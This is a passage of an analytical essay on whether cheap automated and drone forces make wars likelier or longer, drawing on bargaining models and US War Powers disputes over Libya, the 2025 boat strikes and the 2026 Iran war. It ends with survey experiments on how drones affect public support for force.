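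Real gaps can be much larger than that. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. If "almost certain" means 90 percent, the gap was 0.4, and there could have been room for a deal only if the two sides' combined costs were higher than that. Fearon explains that the Japanese knew much more than the Russians about the quality of their own reformed army and about Russian weaknesses in the region. They could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

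Fearon's general explanation of why rational governments fight is that they could pool what they know and reach the same estimate of how a war would go, but each can gain by exaggerating or hiding its strength. He adds that analysts with identical facts may also disagree about what a new technology will do in battle, because war is complicated. Machine forces seem likely to make both problems worse for some years, because governments have little experience with them against which to correct a bad estimate. An army's software is also harder to assess by satellite than its tanks, and it can change overnight.

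*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) has a similar result in a model of a government and rebels, where a random shock can make armaments stronger or weaker than expected. A suitable division of resources can keep the peace if the possible shock is small enough, and the less destructive war is, the smaller the shock must be. Very unequal armaments help deter war, because the weaker side expects to lose even with the luckiest possible shock. Sides that are nearly equal will accept only a nearly equal split, which leaves less room for error. If war between rivals of similar strength does become less destructive, the model implies that peace between them should be the hardest to keep.

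### When one side cannot tell what the other will bear

Two governments may agree about who would win and still misjudge each other's resolve, meaning how much cost each will bear to get its way. In Fearon's model, A makes a single final demand for the share it wants, and B either accepts or fights. A knows its own cost of fighting but not B's, *cB*. For simplicity, suppose A considers every value of *cB* between 0 and *C* equally likely.

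A can safely demand *p*, because B would accept that even if war cost it nothing. Say A asks for more, *p* + *k*. B fights if its cost is below *k*, which happens with probability *k*/*C*. A's average result is then

(*k*/*C*)(*p* − *cA*) + (1 − *k*/*C*)(*p* + *k*).

A bigger *k* means a better deal if B gives in, but a greater chance that B will fight. A does best when *k* = (*C* − *cA*)/2, and putting that back into *k*/*C* gives the chance of war:

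(1 − *cA*/*C*)/2.

If *cA* is at least as large as *C*, A asks only for *p* and there is no war. The table shows the outcome for evenly matched sides when automation cuts costs to a tenth.

| Who automates | A's cost | B's highest possible cost | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Both | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 25% |
| Only A | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 47.5% |
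| Only B | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0% |

In this model, automation makes war more likely if only the challenger, A, automates and less likely if only the defender, B, does. When only A automates, it has less to fear from a war, while B may still be willing to give up a great deal to avoid one. A therefore raises its demand from 0.60 to 0.69 and accepts almost twice the risk of war. When only B automates, no demand above 0.50 is worth the risk to A. When both automate, A has less to fear from a war but also less to gain by demanding more, because B's cost of fighting is now at most 0.04. These two changes cancel, so the risk of war stays the same.

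With the same numbers, the average damage per dispute, counting disputes that end peacefully as zero, is about 0.063 without automation, of which A bears 0.05. When only A automates, the total falls slightly, to 0.055, although there are nearly twice as many wars. A's share drops to about 0.01, while B's rises from about 0.013 to 0.045. So Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that rich countries will invade poor ones, could be right about the number of wars and who suffers in them even if total harm doesn't increase.

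The unchanged 25 percent when both sides automate is not a firm prediction, because it depends on A's uncertainty shrinking along with B's costs. If A's cost is 0.2 and B's is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of war is 12.5 percent. If A's cost and B's minimum cost then fall to a tenth of those values but A stays just as uncertain, B's cost is between 0.01 and 0.41, and the chance of war rises to about 46 percent. This second case may be more realistic, because a government can estimate the price of its rival's machines fairly well but still not know how the rival's public would react to a bombed power station.

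Lowering the cost of war can also lead states into disputes they would otherwise have left alone. In *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* (2019), the political scientists Ciara Sterbenz and Robert Trager point to issues that are not quite important enough for a state to use force over. If a state has an even chance of winning something worth 10, it will not fight at a cost of 6 but might at a cost of 1. Sterbenz and Trager suggest that American drone operations in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen may partly reflect this lower cost, but they leave testing the idea to later research. If they are right, the number of wars could rise even if the risk in each dispute stayed the same.

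These figures are all probabilities and cannot be used to predict which crisis will end in war. In his 1999 article *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Shifts in power and the temptation to strike first

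War can also happen when both governments know everything relevant, if one of them is about to become stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out how large the change has to be. Suppose B is strong now, but A's chance of winning a war will soon rise from *p* to *p* + *D*. B would hold off if it could trust A's promise not to use its new strength to demand more. But A would gain by breaking that promise once it was stronger, and no court could enforce it. B knows this, so it may prefer to fight while its odds are still better.

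In Robert Powell's model, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner keeps what remains for good. If B fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If it waits, it will have to give A as much as A could then get by fighting, which leaves B with 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*). Comparing the two, and assuming that both sides care a lot about the future, B attacks when

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left-hand side is what B would lose by waiting, and the right-hand side is the value saved by not fighting. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, B will attack only if waiting would raise A's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys 2 percent, a rise of just over 2 points is enough.

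Shifts that small must happen all the time between great powers, so the prediction would be alarming if war became this cheap. Automation might also make the shifts bigger. Frederick could not have doubled his trained infantry in a year, even with unlimited money, because drilling them took too long. A state with enough factories might double its stock of simple machines in that time, and its rivals would anticipate the increase.

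Wars between great powers may not follow this pattern, for two reasons. First, *d* covers everything a war destroys, including cities, ports and trade, and machines may save the attacker's soldiers without reducing most of that damage. Second, B gains only if victory settles the matter permanently. Destroying A's machines achieves little if A can replace them within months, so B would have to destroy A's ability to make more or take over A altogether, and neither would be a limited war. The historical evidence for the pattern is moderate at best. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stay out.

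An advantage in striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A wins with probability 0.55 if it attacks and 0.45 if it waits for B to attack. With costs of 0.2 each, any split that gives A between 0.35 and 0.65 keeps both sides from attacking. With costs of 0.02, A holds back only if it gets at least 0.53, and B holds back only if A gets at most 0.47. Both would still prefer some splits to war, but neither can trust the other to keep to one. Sterbenz and Trager worry about this because autonomous weapons can observe and act faster than people, which could make a disabling first strike more attractive. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to make other causes of war harder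 to overcome.

### The cost of staying armed

The models so far include the cost of fighting but not the cost of maintaining armies in peacetime. Powell adds peacetime spending and shows that it can give a state a reason to fight. A state that deters its rival has to pay for its forces indefinitely, and if that burden is heavy enough, it may prefer one war that removes the threat for good. Cheap machines can therefore also help keep the peace, by making deterrence less expensive.

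President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that maintaining deterrence indefinitely might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but worried about its cost.

In the simplest version of Powell's model, at least one side prefers war when the share of resources that a war would permanently destroy is smaller than the share that both sides spend each year on deterring each other. If a war would destroy 20 percent and deterrence takes 15 percent, neither side attacks. If machines reduce the destruction to 10 percent and arms spending stays at 15 percent, at least one side prefers war. If arms spending falls too, from 15 to 5 percent, neither side attacks.

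So the effect of cheap machines depends on whether they save more in war or in peace. They might not save anything in peace, because each government cares how its forces compare with its rival's. If the price falls by two-thirds and both sides buy three times as many machines, they spend as much as before and neither is any safer. A treaty limiting numbers could preserve the saving, but only if each side could check that the other was complying.

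### Two powers and a third country

Great powers more often quarrel over other countries than over their own territory. The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026) uses a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country. It concludes that advances in autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war, and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and the dissertation describes each one as a marginal incentive for American rivals to use force.

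Better prospects of success would not change the chance of war in Fearon's simplest model, which is (1 − *cA*/*C*)/2 and does not depend on *p*. A stronger A demands more, and B, knowing it is weaker, concedes more. A third country is in a different position, because its survival may depend on a distant protector keeping its promise to defend it. An attacker with better prospects has more reason to hope that the protector will decide that defending the country is not worth the effort.

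This helps explain why the dissertation advises the United States to improve its chances of winning as well as to make mobilization cheaper. Lowering the economic cost of the war itself does less to convince anyone that help will come. The advice may be hard to follow, because a cheap drone saves money both when the army moves it into position and when the enemy shoots it down, and rivals can buy similar drones.

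Powell's article gives an example of how political benefits can lead to war. Suppose a ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power if it keeps the peace and a 60 percent chance if it wins a war. While in power, it has to give the opposition at least a fifth of the state's resources, and it would get the same share if it lost power. The two countries are evenly matched. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, there are still settlements that the faction and the foreign government both prefer to war. If war destroys only 2 percent, there are none, even though the two countries as a whole would be better off at peace. With so little destroyed, the faction chooses war because it keeps most of the benefit and shares the loss with everyone else.

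### Gartzke's war between machines

The winner takes everything in most of Fearon's and Powell's examples, so their models are about whether a war starts and explain much less about its intensity or length. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, tried to address intensity and length with a thought experiment, since nobody has yet fought a war without human combatants.

Gartzke began with an old episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation and the people counted as dead report to disintegration booths. The planets would learn from such a war how much each was willing to suffer, but nothing about whose real weapons were better. If robots did the fighting, the two sides would find out whose weapons were better but learn little about each other's willingness to suffer, unless the machines were very valuable compared with whatever was in dispute. He thinks wars usually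 end when both sides have learned enough to agree about how further fighting would go, so a war from which they learn less should take longer to end.

In the one-sided version, a rich state sends machines against people. Its government needs less political support to use force, so it uses force more often and in places it would once have left alone. But its enemy has reason to think the rich state does not care much about the war, since it may have joined only because machines made fighting easy. The enemy cannot win a battle against the machines and gains little by destroying them, so it hides, waits, and looks for people it can hurt, such as the rich state's leaders, supply workers, allies and civilians.

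Gartzke expects some places to become more peaceful, because weaker opponents may give in without a fight where the machines are obviously superior. He expects fighting to move to places where the outcome is less clear, rather than increase everywhere. He also accepts that opponents who are unwilling to attack civilians will have to concede, so his prediction about civilians applies only to opponents who can reach them and are willing to kill them.

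His main example of how such attacks could succeed is a poor fit. In 1993 the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. But they were soldiers on a raid, so the case shows how military casualties restrain a government, not how it responds when civilians are killed at home. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, most of them civilians, the United States invaded Afghanistan and stayed for twenty years. Enemies may still attack civilians because they have no better option, but such attacks could easily make the war longer and more intense, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay also predicted.

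In the two-sided version, both states have machine armies and one army destroys the other. Gartzke asks why the loser would then give up. It has lost only equipment and its people are unharmed, so it may concede a minor dispute, but otherwise it can build new machines and try again. The winner has to stop it from rearming, and the obvious way is to destroy or seize its factories. In earlier wars, a conqueror gained future soldiers and taxpayers along with land. If armies come from factories, land matters less to military power and industry matters more, so the choice of targets changes.

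Destroying an enemy's machines and factories may not end the war, because its government can still refuse to surrender. Gartzke expects the winner to then turn to killing people, because that is the loss its enemy cares about most. He compares this with the Allied bombing in the Second World War, which moved gradually from military targets to cities because crews could not aim accurately enough.

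The argument depends heavily on what the machines can do after winning a battle. Gartzke distinguishes conquest, which doesn't need the loser's consent, from coercion, which does. He cites the weeks of one-sided bombing in 1991 that failed to persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait as evidence that destroying equipment settles little. But the war ended soon afterwards, when a ground army drove the Iraqis out. If robots could take and hold territory as that army did, the loser's refusal would not matter much. Gartzke also suggests that cheap ground robots could do much of the routine work of an occupation, which would make conquest attractive again. Machine wars between states may therefore be indecisive at first but become more decisive once machines can police a city as well as destroy things.

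Wars also may not end sooner when they reveal more. Powell reports that the average war between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months, while 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He quotes Fearon as saying that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite well. They continue anyway, often because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. If that is usually why wars last so long, robot battles would not lengthen them much by revealing less.

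Wars could still last longer if a government loses only machines, because it then has less reason to stop fighting, whatever it has learned. Powell's objection does not refute this simpler argument as long as the government can afford to replace the machines.

Gartzke also claims that heavy loss of life tends to make wars more decisive, at least when one side has a technological advantage. The Seven Years' War fits this claim poorly, since it killed tens of thousands of Prussian soldiers and left the borders in Germany unchanged. So does the Iran-Iraq War, which lasted eight years and left the border roughly where it had been. Heavy losses may show resolve, but if both sides are very determined, they can keep fighting for years.

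Finally, his argument is weaker if the machines are expensive. He acknowledges that any costly loss reveals something about resolve, and a government that sacrifices a fleet it cannot replace is plainly serious. He also notes that Britain and Germany kept their battleships in port for most of the First World War because they were too valuable to risk. States might protect their best machines in the same way, and then either have to send people to fight or avoid the war. Cheap, expendable machines are therefore much more likely than expensive ones to produce the long, inconclusive fighting he describes.

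### Whether cheap threats are believable

Gartzke argues, in part, that a state that risks only machines cannot show that it means what it says. Sterbenz and Trager disagree, at least when the opponent is weak. Most of their evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, which they count as autonomous weapons. They start from the usual theory, in which a threat is believable only if a bluffing government would not have been willing to make it. Governments make their threats believable by spending money they cannot get back on preparations, or by making it embarrassing or expensive for themselves to back down.

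But how much a government must sacrifice to make a threat credible depends on how much it would lose by fighting. If it would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat, its opponent has little reason to suspect a bluff. Sterbenz and Trager note that no American pilot died in any of the 568 drone strikes they count from 2002 to 2015. A country threatened with another strike had reason to take the threat seriously even if the United States had not mobilized an army.

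This argument is persuasive for the threat to start a war, but less so for the threat to keep fighting one. A target can believe that the first strike will come and still expect the attacker to lose interest after a year, or after the first attack on the attacker's own citizens. Gartzke is concerned with the resolve to keep fighting, which low costs do not demonstrate. Together, the two arguments suggest that a rich state will often win small concessions quickly but will have trouble persuading a determined enemy to give up something important.

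Sterbenz and Trager see problems for strong states as well. A government can ordinarily show that it is serious by making a demand that might provoke its rival into arming or finding allies. A very powerful state risks little by making such a demand, so the demand is weak evidence that the state is serious. Such a state may instead rely on its reputation for carrying out threats. Sterbenz and Trager expect more conflict on balance. Reputation helps prevent some wars by making intentions clearer, but it also gives both sides a reason to fight over things they would otherwise have let go, because each worries about looking weak in the next dispute.

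The models predict much less change between states of similar strength. Most of a state's losses in war come from enemy attacks, and a great power with robots can still lose its cities to another great power's missiles. In the extreme case of a full-scale war between two nuclear powers, *cA* and *cB* would remain large even if neither side sent any soldiers to fight. The tenfold fall in the worked examples would apply only to clashes between them that both sides kept small.

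Mobilizing machines instead of soldiers is also a poor way for one great power to convince another of its resolve. This complicates the RAND dissertation's advice, because an ally's protector may find it easier to send machines but harder to show that it would stay if the war spread to its own territory. Sterbenz and Trager expect governments in this position to keep using tripwire forces, which are garrisons too small to stop an invasion, stationed where an invader would have to kill them and so draw their country into the war. They argue that as robots take over more of the fighting, the willingness to risk human lives will become an even stronger sign of resolve, so a great power could automate most of its army and still deliberately station some soldiers where they might die.

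## Libya in 2011 and the boat strikes of 2025: war powers when no soldier is at risk

A government that stations soldiers where they might die shows its rivals that it is serious. In the United States, danger to soldiers can also affect how long a president may legally fight without a vote in Congress. The Obama and Trump administrations both argued that this time limit did not apply to campaigns that put few or no Americans in danger.

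### The 60-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in November 1973 because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Vietnam War had made Congress more concerned about presidents using force without its authorization. A president who sends forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report this to Congress within 48 hours and then end their involvement within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it. He can take up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

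The deadline matters because it changes what happens if Congress does nothing. Without it, the war continues unless opponents pass a bill to stop it. The president can veto that bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so he can keep fighting with the support of little more than a third of one chamber. If the operation counts as hostilities, the deadline applies and the president needs a majority in both chambers to continue.

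The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". Senator Jacob Javits, one of its main sponsors, admitted in 1973 that the term was vague and said the president would have to decide. According to a House report from the same year, the drafters replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they thought it somewhat broader.

A federal court later said the law was meant to prevent another Vietnam, in which a president gradually built up American involvement until Congress faced a full-scale war it could not in practice stop. So the law mainly limits how long a war lasts. It does much less to prevent one from starting, although a president who expects to need a vote in two months may be more careful.

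### Koh's argument about Libya

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing the forces of Muammar Qaddafi, who was threatening to crush an uprising in Libya. President Obama reported this to Congress within 48 hours, and in early April the United States handed command to NATO. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on May 20. Congress had not authorized the campaign, but the bombing continued until October.

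Harold Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest defense of this in *Libya and War Powers*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He accepted that the law applied to Obama but argued that by then American forces were not in the kind of hostilities that trigger the deadline.

He began by saying that neither Congress nor the courts had ever defined "hostilities", so its meaning had to come from how presidents and Congress had applied the word since 1973. In 1975 Congress had asked the executive branch how it understood the term, and government lawyers replied that it generally meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. They suggested that it need not cover limited missions or occasional attacks that posed little overall threat to American forces.

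Koh then listed four features of the Libya operation that together kept it outside the deadline:

- The mission was limited, because the United States was supporting a NATO operation to protect civilians.
- The exposure of American forces was limited. There had been no American casualties, no significant threat of them and no exchanges of fire with Libyan forces.
- The risk of escalation was limited, since there were no American ground troops and little chance of a wider war with heavy casualties.
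- The military means were limited. Most of the American contribution was intelligence and refueling, and American strikes were confined to suppressing air defenses and attacking particular targets with remotely piloted Predator aircraft.

The exposure of American forces depends entirely on the danger to Americans, and the risk of escalation depends largely on it. Koh also argued that Congress in 1973 had been "principally concerned with the safety of U.S. forces". He cited the law's wording, which refers to introducing American forces into hostilities, and denied being indifferent to the deaths of other people.

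But the limits on mission and means do not depend on who is in danger. The United States could have flattened Libyan cities with drones without suffering more casualties, but Koh could not then have called the violence modest in frequency, intensity and severity, as he did. He said his conclusion might have been different if any of the four features had been absent. His argument could therefore cover a small war fought with machines, but not obviously a large one.

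### How Congress and other lawyers answered

Other government lawyers had already disagreed with Koh. The journalist Charlie Savage reported that Obama had overridden lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments, including the Office of Legal Counsel, which normally gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice. According to emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*, the committee invited those lawyers to the hearing, but they declined.

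In his own testimony that day, *Libya and War Powers*, Louis Fisher (2011) objected that, on the administration's reading, a country with superior weapons could pulverize another without being in hostilities or at war. This was somewhat unfair to Koh, who had made the modest scale of the strikes part of his case, but it was a reasonable warning about what might happen if a later administration kept his point about American casualties and dropped the rest.

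Senator Richard Lugar asked Koh in writing whether American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya. Koh answered in *Questions for the Record* (Koh, 2011) that, for the purposes of international law, they were. This answer was awkward because the drafters of the War Powers Resolution had chosen "hostilities" as the broader term. In *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, the law professor Robert Chesney (2011) thought Koh struggled with this objection. It is odd for a war to be an armed conflict but not hostilities, even if, as Koh could reply, the two terms belong to different bodies of law with different purposes.

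Congress did not settle the dispute over Libya. Leaders of both parties had at first accepted that the operation was lawful, and Senator John Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said, "No American is being shot at." In June 2011 the House refused to authorize the campaign but, on the same day, rejected a bill to restrict its funding. Under the War Powers Resolution, the American role should have ended at the deadline unless Congress approved it, but it continued because the administration had decided that there were no hostilities.

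### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the United States began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs, and it later extended the attacks to the eastern Pacific. President Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later and called it self-defense. The 60-day period under the War Powers Resolution ended on November 3.

Shortly before then, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, told lawmakers that the strikes could continue without their approval. A senior official told reporters that even the broadest accepted reading of the War Powers Resolution covered only operations that put American troops "in harm's way" (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*). The official said the strikes did not endanger troops because the weapons came mostly from uncrewed aircraft,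 which naval vessels launched too far away for the boats' crews to threaten any American. The official also cited legal opinions from the Reagan and Clinton administrations, according to Roll Call (2025).

This public argument is simpler than Koh's. It has no equivalent of the NATO mission or the United Nations mandate, and it rests mostly on whether Americans are in danger. Taken literally, it sets no limit on how many people the United States may kill or for how long, as long as they cannot shoot back.

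The government's full legal argument may be more careful, but the public cannot check because the memo containing it is secret. Judge Paul Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, a ruling in a lawsuit over the memo, dates it to September 5, 2025, three days after the first strike. He also notes that the order for the strikes reportedly did not require the military to identify anyone on board before attacking. In September 2026 he found that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its effective law on the strikes, but that a privilege for presidential advice might still protect it from release. He told the government to show how widely it had shared the memo, and in October he refused to withdraw that demand.

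The attacks were still going on at the end of November 2026, almost 15 months after they began. A strike on November 30 killed six people, bringing the total to at least 246 in the 73 strikes the government had disclosed, according to an Associated Press count in Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Each strike killed between three and four people on average. The campaign is low in intensity but has lasted more than seven times as long as the law allows for unauthorized hostilities. The boat strikes suggest that if machines loosen this legal restraint, the first result may be long, small campaigns.

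The boat strikes do not show that Trump would have stopped if sailors had been in danger. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on the capital. Government lawyers had already concluded that the operation would "not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense", according to AP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026). That opinion concerned the Constitution's requirement that Congress declare war, and it shows the government had other arguments for an operation that did risk American lives.

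### Iran and the restarted clock

The war with Iran tested the deadline in a much larger conflict. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, and this time the Trump administration acknowledged that hostilities had begun. It could hardly have claimed that no Americans were in danger, because its forces in the region were exposed to Iranian missiles and drones.

The Trump administration argued instead that a ceasefire on April 7, after 38 days of fighting, had ended the hostilities, so the deadline no longer applied. Trump told Congress on May 1 that the hostilities had "terminated", though PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that his letter also made clear the war might be far from over. The United States was still blockading Iranian shipping. In Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), the former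 government lawyers Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane reject the administration's argument. Bridgeman says the clock never stopped, because the two sides were still exchanging fire. Finucane notes that the Supreme Court treated a blockade as an act of war during the American Civil War.

Fighting resumed on July 7. Trump sent Congress a new notice, which opened a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). That moved the deadline to September. If the ceasefire had only paused the clock, the time would have run out around the end of July. If a ceasefire instead resets the clock, a president could fight for years without authorization by arranging a pause every couple of months.

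Congress objected more strongly than it had over Libya. In June the House voted 215 to 208 for a resolution to end American involvement. The Senate then adopted it, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026), making it the first such measure in this war to pass both chambers. The war continued after the vote. The measure was a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president for signature, and since a Supreme Court decision in 1983 most lawyers have assumed that such resolutions cannot bind him.

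Republicans then suffered heavy losses in the November midterm elections, partly because of the war. Senator Tim Kaine, who has long opposed unauthorized wars, blamed its unpopularity partly on higher prices for food and fuel. Sixteen days after the election, the Senate rejected another resolution by 51 votes to 48, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. Adam Smith feared that borrowing would hide the cost of a distant war from voters. Fuel prices made the cost of this war visible within months, and would have done so even if machines had replaced soldiers. But the war was still going on at the time of the vote, even though its cost was visible and unpopular.

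### How much the machines matter

Presidents found ways around the limit long before they had armed drones. The table draws mainly on Koh's testimony, in which he cited several earlier operations to show how narrowly presidents had read the law.

| Operation | Danger to American forces | Why the administration said the limit did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 1983 | About 1,600 marines ashore, under repeated attack, with four killed | The marines were not in hostilities |
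| Persian Gulf, 1987–88 | Repeated combat with Iranian forces | Each clash was a separate incident, already closed |
| Libya, 2011 | No casualties and no ground troops | The mission, exposure, escalation risk and means were limited |
| Drug boats, from 2025 | None from the boats, according to officials | The strikes did not put Americans in harm's way |
| Iran, 2026 | Large forces within reach of Iranian weapons | The ceasefire ended the hostilities, and new fighting started a new clock |

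This kind of argument does not require remote or uncrewed weapons. NATO pilots bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, beyond the 60-day limit, and no American died in combat. *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*, an Executive Functions essay on presidential power, groups drones, piloted aircraft and cruise missiles as "light footprint" force, which government lawyers have treated as largely the president's to use unless Congress forbids it. The legally important fact is that the enemy cannot easily hit back. Uncrewed aircraft make this true of more operations, and they let a president keep flying over places where he might hesitate to send a pilot.

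Lebanon also shows that casualties can restrain a president when the deadline does not. Congress declared that hostilities had begun there, but authorized the marines to stay for 18 months. Eleven days after President Reagan signed this into law, a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen. Reagan withdrew the marines about four months later, with more than a year of the authorization left. A machine force would remove much of the pressure that casualties put on a president, and losing that pressure may matter more than the weakening of the legal limit.

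Machines could also make the law harder to enforce in court. Speakers in the Brookings discussion considered who might be able to sue a president over an unauthorized war. Individual members of Congress almost certainly cannot, and the speakers thought a member of the armed forces would have the strongest case. A soldier ordered into battle has an obvious injury to complain of, but a drone operator on a distant ship has a weaker one, and an autonomous weapon has no one on board who could sue.

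All this evidence concerns one country's law and mostly weaker opponents. A war with China or Russia would fail Koh's test almost at once, because the enemy could kill many Americans and the risk of escalation would be obvious. But a president might be able to begin a small clash between machines without triggering the deadline. If the other side then killed Americans, the deadline would apply, but Congress would be voting on whether to leave a war with a great power, which is much harder than voting on whether to enter one.

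Congress could close part of this gap by defining "hostilities." Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, recommend reviving two bills from Joe Biden's presidency that would do so. The Senate bill's definition covers lethal force used by American forces, even remotely, as well as force used against them. The drone strikes in Libya and the attacks on boats would both count. A definition would not have been enough over Iran, where the administration admitted that there had been hostilities and then said they were over. The bills would also shorten the default time limit to 20 days and automatically cut off funds for unauthorized operations, so Congress would not need to find the votes to stop a president. However, a president could veto the bills, and Bridgeman and Finucane doubted in May that so large a reform could pass soon.

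## Experiments on using force when only machines are at risk

The argument over "hostilities" was about what a president may do without asking Congress. Presidents also need some public support for a war, and Geoffrey Hinton feared they would get it more easily if the losses were robots rather than soldiers. Researchers have tested this by describing imaginary conflicts to people and changing only the weapon. They have also asked military officers how they would respond if an enemy destroyed a machine, because that response affects whether a small clash becomes a large one.

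### Whether drones make people readier to fight

For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans in early 2015 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read a mock news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. The 12 versions of the story combined three kinds of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with four purposes: hitting terrorists, stopping mass killings, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, and protecting a government from violent overthrow. About 300 people read each version. The drone stories said that no American personnel would be at risk, the aircraft stories said the target probably had no way to hit a plane, and the ground stories did not mention danger.

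Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops, so they had understood the difference. For all four purposes they supported drone attacks more than ground attacks, and they also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except for stopping mass killings. But the differences were small. Average support for drone attacks was just below "somewhat approve" on a four-step scale, and it was only a little lower for the riskier kinds of attack. The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women, which earlier research had found to be consistent but not overwhelming.

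Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might tip a closely divided public toward war but would not make an unpopular war popular. They also expected that giving weapons more autonomy would add little to this effect, and Bogosian later argued the same.

Even this modest effect may come partly from what readers assume about the war. A person who reads that the president is sending drones may guess things that the story does not mention, such as how dangerous the place would be for troops. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated the design in three experiments but led readers to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops, so the choice of weapon revealed nothing else about the war. Support for the attack was then the same for drones and ground troops.

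This is a problem for Hinton, because the drones in these stories still kept soldiers out of danger. If that mattered a great deal to Americans, the drones should have kept their advantage. His best reply is probably that people don't grieve for imaginary soldiers. The experiments measured support before any soldier had died, while the protests he had in mind came after years of real deaths.

Russian opinion is more relevant to a war between great powers. In the Russian survey in *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, moral arguments changed opinion most and robots made no significant difference, which is consistent with the weather experiments. Together, these results suggest people mostly judge whether a war is right and pay less attention to the equipment. But the Russian result does not rule out a small effect like the one Walsh and Schulzke found, and Russians may be careful about what they tell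 a pollster about war.

### Approving of a weapon and approving of a war

Someone can strongly prefer sending robots to sending soldiers and still oppose the war. Many surveys don't separate these two opinions, because they ask whether people approve of a particular plan that includes the weapon.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested two versions of one scenario in *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019). A hostile state has started developing chemical weapons, and the United States plans to destroy the factory with ground troops, a crewed bomber or drones. In the first version, 78 military officers and 303 members of the public read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and a 50 percent chance of coming under attack, then said whether they would launch it. In the second, 1,609 other members of the public read that the mission was either likely or unlikely to succeed,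 then said whether they approved of the government's plan.

| Force | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch | Public approval if success is unlikely | Public approval if success is likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 31% | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 63% | 57% | 40% | 77% |

The officers were far more willing to launch the mission with drones, although there were only about 26 officers in each group. Most of those who rejected the ground raid thought it too risky or too likely to fail, and several who rejected the bomber suggested a drone or a cruise missile instead. When the public was asked the same question, support barely depended on the type of force and was slightly higher for ground troops than for the other options.

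When Lin-Greenberg asked about approval instead, about 24 percentage points more people approved of using drones than of using ground troops. Part of this large difference probably reflects people's views about the weapon rather than the attack itself. Some people who disapproved of sending a crewed plane explained that they wanted the government to send a drone.

The chance of success mattered even more, raising approval by 37 to 41 points. More people approved of using ground troops who would probably succeed than of using drones that would probably fail. A government with a machine army would therefore still have trouble winning public support for a war it seemed likely to lose.

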